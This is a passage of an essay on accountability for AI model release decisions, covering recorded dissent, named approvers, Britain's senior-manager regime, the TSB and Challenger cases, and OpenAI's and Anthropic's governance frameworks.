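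Evidence about naming dissenters comes from China, where since late 2004 listed companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines such votes up to 2012. It compares directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies cannot explain its results.

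Directors with more of their career ahead of them, or a more valuable reputation, were more likely to dissent. Other companies later rewarded dissenters with more board seats, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Shareholders, lenders and regulators also reacted to the dissents, so a losing vote could still affect the company.

At the Federal Reserve, the prospect of publication made people with careers to build more reluctant to argue, while in China, directors with careers to build were the ones who spoke out. This is probably because they had different audiences. A newcomer at the Federal Reserve who argued badly would look foolish in print, whereas a Chinese director who opposed a dubious deal could show future employers and regulators that she had done her job. A safety researcher on a release committee would have more reason to dissent on the record if other employers valued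 caution, and less if they regarded dissenters as difficult.

Publicity didn't free directors from loyalty, however. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2016) found that Chinese directors tended to dissent in the last 60 days before they or the board's chair left. A director who waits until then has usually let earlier proposals pass without objecting. A member of OpenAI's SAG might likewise speak most frankly in the last two months of her one-year term.

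### The signature that Allan McDonald refused to give

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by phone not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to discuss it privately.

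During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project, was at the launch site and would normally have signed it. He refused, and told NASA officials that he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. His superior Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page to Florida. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

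The request for a signature made McDonald think about defending the decision later, and he refused to approve it. It also left no doubt about who did approve the launch for Thiokol. But it didn't prevent the launch, because NASA accepted someone else's signature.

The fax misleadingly presented its reasoning as an engineering assessment and did not mention that Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching. The NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected or that McDonald had refused to sign. The commission concluded that these officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

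A company can prevent this failure by requiring that any refusal to sign, along with the reasons for it, go to the final decision-maker on the same page as the replacement signature. The replacement may still be right, since the first person could be overcautious, but the chief executive would know that she was choosing between two judgements.

McDonald told the commission about the objections in public. His record of dissent protected his reputation, but Thiokol then moved him to a lesser job and restored him only after members of Congress protested. He went on to lead the redesign of the boosters.

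### What the Deployment Safety Board had approved

Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. A short written record could have settled several disputes that arose from the board, or at least made them much easier to settle.

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. Altman may have misled the directors or been misinformed. If the DSB had sent the directors a list of the three enhancements with a yes or no beside each, they would not have needed to rely on him.

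At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before the DSB had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, described this in a letter to Altman, adding that Microsoft first denied it and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. There was no vote to record in this case, and a record can expose an unapproved release only if every release needs an entry, so that a missing entry means nobody gave permission. Whoever deploys the model should have to confirm that the entry exists before doing so.

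The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, was about whether it needed the DSB's approval. Mowshowitz writes that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need it. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was defensible in itself, but objects to the false account of the lawyer's advice.

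Murati repeated the accusation under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether she believed Altman had told the truth about the legal advice. Her broader complaint, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), was that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite. If that is accurate, a record that both people can read would directly address the problem.

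Musk's lawyers also questioned David Schizer, an expert witness on how nonprofits should be run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. He did not assess whether Altman had done these things.

Altman's reported replies were general. When asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gold and Delouya's (2026) *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* reports that when Musk's lawyer cited former directors' accusations that he was dishonest, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the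 jury sided with Altman. But Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so the jury did not decide what the DSB had approved or what the lawyers had advised.

These disputes mattered because the directors depended on Altman for information. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that he could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each problem, and that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. Whether or not she was right about Altman, a board should be able to find out how a safety committee voted without relying on its chief executive's word.

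### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise to document

Neither company promises to record individual votes, and no other leading developer appears to promise this in its published framework. The two companies' promises about other records differ most in who receives those records without having to ask.

| Reader | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | On request, a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, without highly sensitive details | A lightly redacted Risk Report for all staff with regular clearance, and the full report for at least 200 |
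| Directors | Whatever reports the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requires | The decision, the full report and colleagues' criticism of it, sent promptly after approval |
| Outside evaluators | Access within the scope agreed with each evaluator | When there is an outside review, the report with only the redactions the law requires |
| The public | The reasons for major releases, with redactions where necessary | A redacted report that discloses each redaction |
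| Anyone: votes by member | Not promised | Not promised |

An OpenAI employee can request a summary of a decision only if she knows that it is coming or has been made. The directors on the SSC could demand the SAG's reasoning on every release, but if they ask only when something seems wrong, they will likewise miss the cases in which a serious objection never reached them. A standing request for every SAG recommendation, with the name and reasons of anyone who disagreed, would solve this without changing the framework.

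Anthropic sends more to its directors automatically. It must document every report that someone may have broken its policy and update the board on these reports every quarter, including those that turn out to be unfounded. A director can therefore learn that complaints are increasing before an investigator has confirmed any of them.

Recording individual votes would add less at Anthropic, where a release usually needs approval from only two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A release therefore shows that both approved, though a record of each person's reasons would still be valuable. When the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report, the outcome no longer shows how each person voted, so the company should record those votes.

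#### What embedded evaluators can see

Outsiders who work inside a company could check a record without publishing it. The four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 are the obvious candidates. Suppose one of them could read the SAG's files after three of seven members had opposed a release. As things stand, it might find the SAG's recommendation and reasoning but not the disagreement. It could ask the members, but Apollo's agreement restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. If a document recorded the disagreement, the evaluator would at least know what to ask OpenAI to confirm.

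Anthropic's outside reviewers have fewer restrictions on what they publish. They may criticise both the report and the company's conduct, provided they don't disclose confidential information. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. The policy entitles them to the Risk Report, but not to the internal criticism that the directors receive. Someone reviewing the quality of a decision would want to see the best objections from the company's staff and how the approvers answered them.

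Timing limits these reviews too. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report, which would help most when those two bodies have to approve it.

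### Lawsuits, privilege and shareholders

Companies have an understandable reason to write less down. If a reviewer records that the safeguards are too weak and the model then causes harm, lawyers for the victims will quote her. General Motors employees who took no notes at safety meetings believed they were doing what the company's lawyers wanted. But without records, a company can't prove that it considered a danger carefully, and if the minutes don't mention the danger, courts may infer that the directors never discussed it.

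Attorney–client privilege can offer some protection, because it keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that the privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make a test result secret.

A company might still ask its lawyers to run the whole safety review, hoping to keep more of it privileged. That would make the record much less useful. Showing a privileged document to outsiders usually ends the privilege, so the company would have a reason to keep the record from its embedded evaluators. The company also couldn't easily produce the favourable parts in its own defence and withhold the rest. It would do better to put legal advice in a separate annex and treat the votes, the evidence and the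 safety reasons as ordinary business records.

Shareholders can demand some of these records. Delaware lets them inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and they often do this before deciding whether to sue. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the law limits them mainly to specified formal documents, including board and committee minutes and the materials given to directors for their decisions. They generally can't get emails and messages unless the company lacks the formal records or they can meet a demanding test.

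The change makes formal minutes more important, since they are now most of what a shareholder will see. It also leaves a large gap for AI releases. The SAG is a management committee, so its votes are not board minutes, and a shareholder could normally obtain them only if somebody had given them to the directors. Shareholders in the invented company would have been unable to obtain page 19 for the same reason. The SSC's records are even harder to obtain, because the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. A company could keep a dissent from shareholders by not sending it to the board, which is another reason to make sending it compulsory.

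### Who should see the votes, and when

| Who sees individual votes | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, after a secret ballot | Members can oppose the chief executive safely | Nobody can hold a member accountable for a careless vote |
| The board and embedded evaluators | People who can act learn of dissent before the release | They may be too close to the company to act |
| The public, after a delay | Members know that outsiders will eventually judge them | The members may have left by then |
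| The public, at once | Outsiders can respond while the model is new | Members may settle the vote beforehand or play to the audience |

A committee can publish its members' votes promptly while keeping some of their discussions private. Since 2015 the Bank of England has published each interest-rate committee member's vote on the same day it announces the decision. It waits eight years to publish transcripts of the meetings where members vote, and it publishes no transcripts of their earlier discussions. Kevin Warsh recommended this approach in a 2014 review for the bank because he wanted members to be able to think aloud before they had to defend a position.

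Members of FDA advisory panels used to vote aloud in turn. They now vote simultaneously by pressing buttons, after which the panel announces each member's vote and asks for the reasons. Members can no longer wait to see which way the vote is going, but they still have to explain their choices.

For an AI company, the best arrangement is probably a simultaneous written vote that goes to the chief executive, the board and any embedded evaluators before the release. The public could see the totals and the reasons on each side at release, and the names a year or two later. Eight years would be too long, since the model would be obsolete and most of the people involved would have moved on. After a serious accident, the company should hand over the names at once, at least to investigators.

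Early disclosure inside the company exposes dissenters to the chief executive, who may control their jobs. The Chinese evidence suggests that people will accept some exposure if others reward them for it, but a junior researcher has less to fall back on than a director with several board seats. Companies could stop executives from deciding whether to reappoint the committee members who review their releases. A committee could also begin with an anonymous poll. If the poll shows three doubters and the named vote shows one, the board has important information about the committee's doubts without knowing who changed sides.

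### A sample record

The invented company's committee could have filled in a record like this one.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we release version 4.1, with misuse filter B, to all paying customers on 12 May? |
| Alternatives | Release to 50 trusted customers; wait 20 days and finish the hacking tests |
| Evidence | Full reports of the four review teams, attached |
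| Gaps, as stated by the teams | The hacking team had 10 of its usual 30 days and did not test the model with ordinary hacking tools (page 19) |
| What would reverse the decision | The missing test, or any customer's activity, shows that the model and ordinary tools can together break into a well-defended network |
| Who will check | The deputy head of safety, who will finish the test by 1 June and may suspend access |

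The votes follow, with what each member had read.

| Member | Read | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Full reports | Yes | The missing test is unlikely to change the result |
| Head of products | Summary | Yes | The filter blocked nearly all harmful requests |
| Head of engineering | Summary | Yes | The model did well in every test the team ran |
| Head of policy | Summary | Yes | Accepts the chair's view of the missing test |
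| Head of research | Summary | No | Doubts the tests, because ten days is too short |

The teams fill in the line about gaps themselves, so the chair can't leave out page 19 by saying nothing. He could still play it down, but only in writing, beside his name. An investigator could see from the head of policy's entry that one of the four yes votes rested on the chair's judgement and not on separate knowledge. The head of policy might also notice this and ask to read the page before voting.

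The committee still approves the release in this version, though it might have chosen the 50 customers instead after seeing that option written next to the missing test. Members could also learn to write safe phrases that fit any model. Requiring each member to name the strongest evidence against their own vote would make that harder, because a stock answer would stand out when the evidence differed each time.

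Written conditions for reversing a decision help most after the release. People tend to explain away bad news about something they approved, but their colleagues can hold them to a condition they wrote beforehand. In the invented case, the deputy would have run the missing test by 1 June, more than two months before the attack on the hospitals, and could have suspended access without calling another meeting.

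The chief executive, who can overrule the head of research, signs the same document below the votes, so she can't say later that she thought everyone had agreed.

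## Making one named person answer for the release

The chief executive's signature on that record could make her answerable for the release, as well as showing that she had read the record. A company can decide that one named person must approve each release and will answer for it, whatever the committee recommends. The committee's votes then count as advice. The named person may be the chief executive or an officer with no other job, but everyone has to know beforehand who it is. British banks have worked under rules like this since 2016, and their experience is the best evidence of what such rules achieve.

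### Bankers who had all decided together

The British government's rescue of failing banks after the 2008 crisis took £133 billion in cash at its peak, yet few senior bankers were punished. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, found that executives had escaped mostly by pleading ignorance. Some had taken care to stay ignorant because they knew that regulators wouldn't punish them for what they couldn't see. Those who couldn't plead ignorance argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so nobody in particular was to blame. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects all stab the victim.

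Regulators already vetted senior bankers individually, but the vetting did not give them clear duties. When a bank failed, regulators could seldom show that the failure fell within any one person's job. The commission therefore proposed that banks assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would remain fully accountable for it even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee that voted unanimously.

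### Statements, maps and reasonable steps

The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later for insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

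Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties she answers for, and every firm keeps a responsibilities map of its management and governance arrangements. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that some duties are compulsory. A bank must make somebody responsible for outsourcing, for instance, and somebody responsible for how it handles whistle-blowers. Because the bank has to name a person for each of these duties, two teams can't each assume that the other has the job. The regulators also approve senior managers before they start. An AI company chooses who approves its releases, and no outsider checks whether that person is competent.

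After a failure, the regulators ask whether the responsible manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. The commission had wanted managers to bear the burden of proof. According to an article on Mondaq, the government dropped that idea in 2015, so the regulator must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

Under this test, a manager who asked sensible questions and got convincing answers is not at fault, even if a disaster follows. A manager who never asked can be at fault, which removes the advantage of staying ignorant. In the invented company, the chief executive would have to explain why she cut the hacking team's time by two-thirds and didn't ask what the team had left out.

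### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

One case under the regime concerned a go/no-go decision much like the decision to release an AI model. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system over a single weekend. The data arrived intact, but the system began failing almost immediately. Online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, all 550 branches had problems, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

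Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's technology, managing the move, and dealing with its main supplier, SABIS. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish owner, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers on 4 April to confirm that they were ready. The next day it told Abarca in writing that three had done so and that it expected no trouble with the fourth. The suppliers' assurances were partly predictions, and all but one of the suppliers listed tasks or tests they hadn't finished. Abarca didn't ask for updated assurances. On 17 April he attested that SABIS was prepared and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

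The board met the next day, with a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. It contained an attestation from each senior executive, and these were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. SABIS's letter was in an online archive but not in the board's papers, so the directors saw a named person's assurance but not the evidence for it. Once the move was complete, TSB had practically no way to return to its old system.

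The PRA decided that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps. Parts of the new system had gone live months earlier and performed badly, but he hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS. He also hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. His conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. The PRA did not find him dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the move from its original date in November 2017.

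The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. TSB paid the two regulators £48.65 million in fines and its customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

Investigators at General Motors struggled to identify any decision-maker, but at TSB, the regulators could see from Abarca's statement of responsibilities whom to question. Even so, the fine came five years after the failure. Abarca had known since 2016 that he would answer for the move, but he still didn't read his supplier's letter sceptically enough.

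### How often regulators punish anyone

Few senior managers have been penalised as Abarca was. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, covers investigations from January 2022 into 2024. The FCA closed 32 investigations of senior managers in that time. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 without formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the possible breaches of the regime during the investigation. It banned nobody. New investigations fell from 12 in 2022 and 11 in 2023 to one in 2024 by the time of the reply.

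The number of cases then rose a little. The law firm Ashurst reports in *A View From The Exchange* (2025) that the FCA opened cases against seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025. Ashurst suspects that they worked at smaller firms. Another law firm, Linklaters, calculates that open investigations cover about one in 5,000 senior manager posts.

That figure understates the danger to a manager whose project has just failed, since most managers never oversee anything like TSB's migration. But finding out who was at fault takes a long time. The FCA investigations of all kinds that closed in those nine months had lasted 62 months on average. According to HSF Kramer (2025), the FCA has pointed to five recent investigations that reached a public outcome in less than 16 months. Even in 16 months, an AI company can replace a model several times.

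Under a separate legal duty in the regime, regulators can also act against a senior manager if her firm breaks a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. By May 2026 they had brought no case under this duty, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*, a lawyers' assessment of the reforms. (The PRA fined Abarca under a conduct rule with a similar test.) We can't tell from the lack of cases alone whether managers have become more careful or regulators find negligence too hard to prove.

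### Whether bankers behave differently

Bankers think the regime works. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation survey, 94% of the senior managers who responded had seen positive changes in behaviour, and about 95% of firms agreed. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq.

These are opinions, and respondents to the PRA's survey were giving theirs to their own regulator. The financial journalist Lindsay Reid also points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey reached less than a tenth of the firms covered. Neither survey measured whether banks made fewer serious mistakes. The PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had led firms to cut the pay of managers responsible for failures more often.

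The PRA's supervisors say the statements also help them find out who is responsible for a new risk so that they can question that person, usually long before anything has gone wrong. This may explain how a regime with so few punishments could still change behaviour. Someone who expects a supervisor to ask about a missing test next month has a reason to arrange it now. No regulator puts such questions to the person who approves an AI release, so an AI company that copied only the job title would miss much of the benefit.

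### The reforms of 2026 and the exception for AI

Britain is now loosening the regime to reduce the burden on business and drive growth, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025). The first changes took effect in April 2026, and the government eventually wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms may now take up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to their statements and maps. An AI company can reorganise its safety teams in a few weeks, so a six-month-old map might name people who have left.

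On 22 October 2026 the two regulators proposed going further by abolishing the certification of less senior staff and letting firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Firms would keep their statements and maps up to date but hand them over only on request. According to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026), the regulators accept that some of these changes may increase risk. The final rules should take effect in the second half of 2027.

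As an exception, the regulators would still approve each chief operations officer in advance because of the dangers from AI and cyber incidents, and would reconsider this after two years, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). They have not created a separate post for AI. In its *AI Update* (2024), the FCA took the view that a firm's use of AI already falls within the duties of whichever senior manager runs that part of the business. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers.

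The rules above apply to financial firms that use AI. Companies that build the models are outside the regime unless they also run a regulated financial business. A bank manager may therefore have to answer for a model whose maker has not named anyone as responsible for it. The PRA's position in Abarca's case was that managers cannot outsource their responsibilities, so the bank manager couldn't simply rely on the maker's assurance that the model was safe.

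### Medicines and company accounts

In the European Union, a company may not put a batch of medicine on the market until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the product's licence require. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, with a suitable university education and practical experience. Colleagues can do much of the checking, but only a Qualified Person can certify the batch. National authorities can suspend her from the role when they open proceedings against her for failing in her duties.

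The Qualified Person has an easier question to answer than someone approving an AI model. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and approved a specification for it, so she only has to judge whether the batch meets that specification. Whoever cleared GPT-6 Astra had to judge it against a standard that OpenAI had only just set. It is also hard to measure how much safer Qualified Persons make medicines, because European manufacturers can't operate without one, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

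The evidence on company accounts is better. In 2002, after Enron and WorldCom published false accounts, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which makes the chief executive and finance chief of each listed company certify every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have read the report, that it is accurate to their knowledge, that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

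In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices barely responded to the first certifications, in the summer of 2002. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the act managers did less to flatter their results through accounting choices, but more by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The act also tightened audits and much else, so certification accounts for only part of these changes.

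An AI company could move its risks in a similar way. If a named person must sign for every new model but not for updates, staff have a reason to call a new model an update. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already decides which borderline cases fall under the company's framework. The person who signs for releases should also sign each decision to exempt a release from that requirement.

A certificate that covers only what the signer knows can also let the signer escape liability by pleading ignorance. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud, and he maintained that they had hidden it from him. Under the "reasonable steps" test, the jury would also have had to consider whether he had tried to find out.

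### What the rules for AI companies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British approach. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its chapter on safety must divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts, and the code describes one division that it treats as sufficient:

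| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board |
| Owning the risks and managing them day to day | The executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Checking for the board that the system works | The head of internal audit or an outside firm |

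The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The third row is the most useful for release decisions, because it separates the executive who monitors the risks from those who gain from the launch. But the code covers risk management in general. It doesn't require one person to approve each release, and the company pays the fine if it breaks the AI Act.

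California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. The state can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation. Each company decides whether those practices include a named person. The law also protects employees who work on severe risks when they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

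New York came closer to making developers name the people responsible. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with rules modelled on California's, which require governance practices but don't assign responsibility to a particular post. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

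Under the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). An auditor could check whether a company has a named approver and whether that person saw the evidence. But a safety team is another group whose members can each blame the others. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January 2027, could address this by requiring each company to name the team's leader and state what that person can refuse.

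### Two companies at OpenAI, one officer at Anthropic

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes.

This tells a regulator which company to fine, and a company can pay far more than any employee. It doesn't say which person should have asked about a missing test. The Irish directors come closest, and outsiders can look up their names in Ireland's company register. But they sit on the board of a subsidiary, while the chief executive or a designate decides on releases for the whole group. If the directors thought a model too dangerous for Europe, they would have to oppose the people who control their company. (The framework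 is a public summary of a longer document for the EU, which may name the executives who own each risk.)

Anthropic instead has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) with a list of duties. The RSO shares in approving releases and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's safety policy. This review could matter a great deal because a promise to a customer can fix a release date months before anyone has tested the model. The RSO also monitors whether the people carrying out the policy have enough resources. In the invented company, an officer with that duty would have had to deal with the hacking team's ten days.

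Anthropic's arrangement falls short of the EU code's model in one respect, because its policy doesn't bar the RSO from running research. Jared Kaplan was the company's chief science officer when he took the post. An officer who leads research knows the models better than an outsider would, and colleagues will find him hard to ignore, but he is also judging his own department's work, as Abarca was when he vouched for a supplier he used to run. No law lets a regulator question, fine or ban the RSO for a poor decision, so the RSO answers mainly to the company's board and trustees.

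### Someone to take the blame

A named person who lacks real control can end up shielding an organisation from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with complex machines can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the machine and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

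An AI company could create such a post without meaning to. Suppose the invented company appoints a release officer who receives only summaries, can't move the launch date and has one day to sign. She would be the obvious person to dismiss after the attack on the hospitals, although she had less control over the release than almost anyone else who approved it. The chief executive might even prefer this arrangement, since handing over a decision can shift the blame for it, as Bartling and Fischbacher found.

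Britain responded by putting the responsibility on people senior enough to act on it. Abarca, for example, had the power to demand better evidence. But he wasn't the only one at fault. TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and in 2019 the firm found that the directors themselves had not challenged the plan adequately. Naming one person should therefore add to the accountability of the others, not replace it. The PRA takes this view of boards, and most of the people it consulted agreed. In an AI company, the chief executive should still answer for whatever she controls, such as the launch date, the testing budget and the choice of release officer.

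### Too much caution, or too little

A person who expects to take the blame for a harmful release may also refuse good ones. Suppose a successful launch is worth 2 units to the release officer, perhaps as a bonus, and she would always lose her job after a disaster, which she counts as a loss of 100 units. She expects to gain from approving a model only if its probability of disaster *p* satisfies 100*p* < 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below about 2%. If the board would accept a risk of up to 5%, she will refuse every model with a risk between about 2% and 5%.

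The "reasonable steps" test changes this, because she can protect herself by checking carefully. If careful work cuts her chance of dismissal after a disaster to one in ten, her expected loss from a disaster falls to 10 units, and she gains from approving any model with a risk below about 17%. Now she is too lenient, because the bonus still rewards her for every launch. The company can fix this by paying her the same whether or not it releases a model. Then, if the board has set a standard, she has little to gain from being stricter or more lenient than it requires.

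Defensive people also write too much documentation, such as TSB's enormous memorandum with its nearly identical attestations. Limiting such documents to, say, ten pages, with the full evidence attached, would make it harder to hide a doubt.

The job may also be hard to fill. Before the British regime began, some people feared that it would deter good outside candidates, and the PRA later heard that firms might cautiously nominate people who resembled their existing executives. The PRA also found that managers had become less nervous as they got used to the rules. An AI company might have more trouble, since few people understand both the models and the dangers, and many of them could earn as much in a job with less personal risk. But if no one is named, the same people will still approve releases without being clearly responsible for them, and a candidate who would take the job only on those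 terms is probably unsuited to it.

### Blame and the reporting of mistakes

Safety researchers raise the more serious objection that people who fear blame hide their mistakes. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot, and the psychologist James Reason helped develop the idea of a "just culture", in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. In Denmark, for example, after a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors, they filed more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. The controllers had presumably been making such errors all along, but now their managers could learn from them.

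An AI company depends on its staff to report warning signs. At OpenAI, several groups of staff saw such signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An engineer who thinks that reporting a strange test result will get a colleague fired may decide that the result was probably nothing.

The two ideas can work together if the company applies them to different people. Engineers and testers should be safe when they report a mistake, including their own. The named approver should answer for whether she encouraged such reports and what she did with them. Reason also recommends asking whether an equally qualified colleague would have done the same under the same conditions. If so, punishing one person achieves little, because the conditions would lead the next one into the same mistake. The PRA asked a similar question about Abarca when it compared his conduct with the range of reasonable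 responses.

The person who approves releases shouldn't be the only one who receives whistle-blowers' reports, because some of them will be about her. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted a named non-executive director, usually the chair, to oversee whistle-blowing and be personally accountable if a whistle-blower suffers. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, but it doesn't name anyone who must answer for retaliation if it happens.

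### What the job needs

The invented company could write its release officer a statement of responsibilities like this one.

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answers for | Whether each model's safeguards meet the board's written standard when it goes out |
| Does not answer for | The launch date and the testing budget, which belong to the chief executive |
| May | Refuse a release, set conditions, extend any test and suspend a model after release |
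| Sees | Every team's full report, and may question any tester without a manager present |
| If the chief executive overrules her | The chief executive signs in her own name, and the board receives both opinions before the release |
| Pay | Fixed, with no bonus for launches |
| Removal | Only by a vote of the directors who are not executives, who must record their reasons |
| During absence | A named deputy, with the handover recorded |

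The power to extend a test matters because an officer who can only approve or refuse will hesitate to stop a launch over one gap. With that power, she can ask for 20 more days without accusing anyone of recklessness. Access to the testers matters because a full report can still be misleading. Abarca's suppliers had listed their unfinished tasks, and calling each supplier in the final week would have shown whether those tasks were done.

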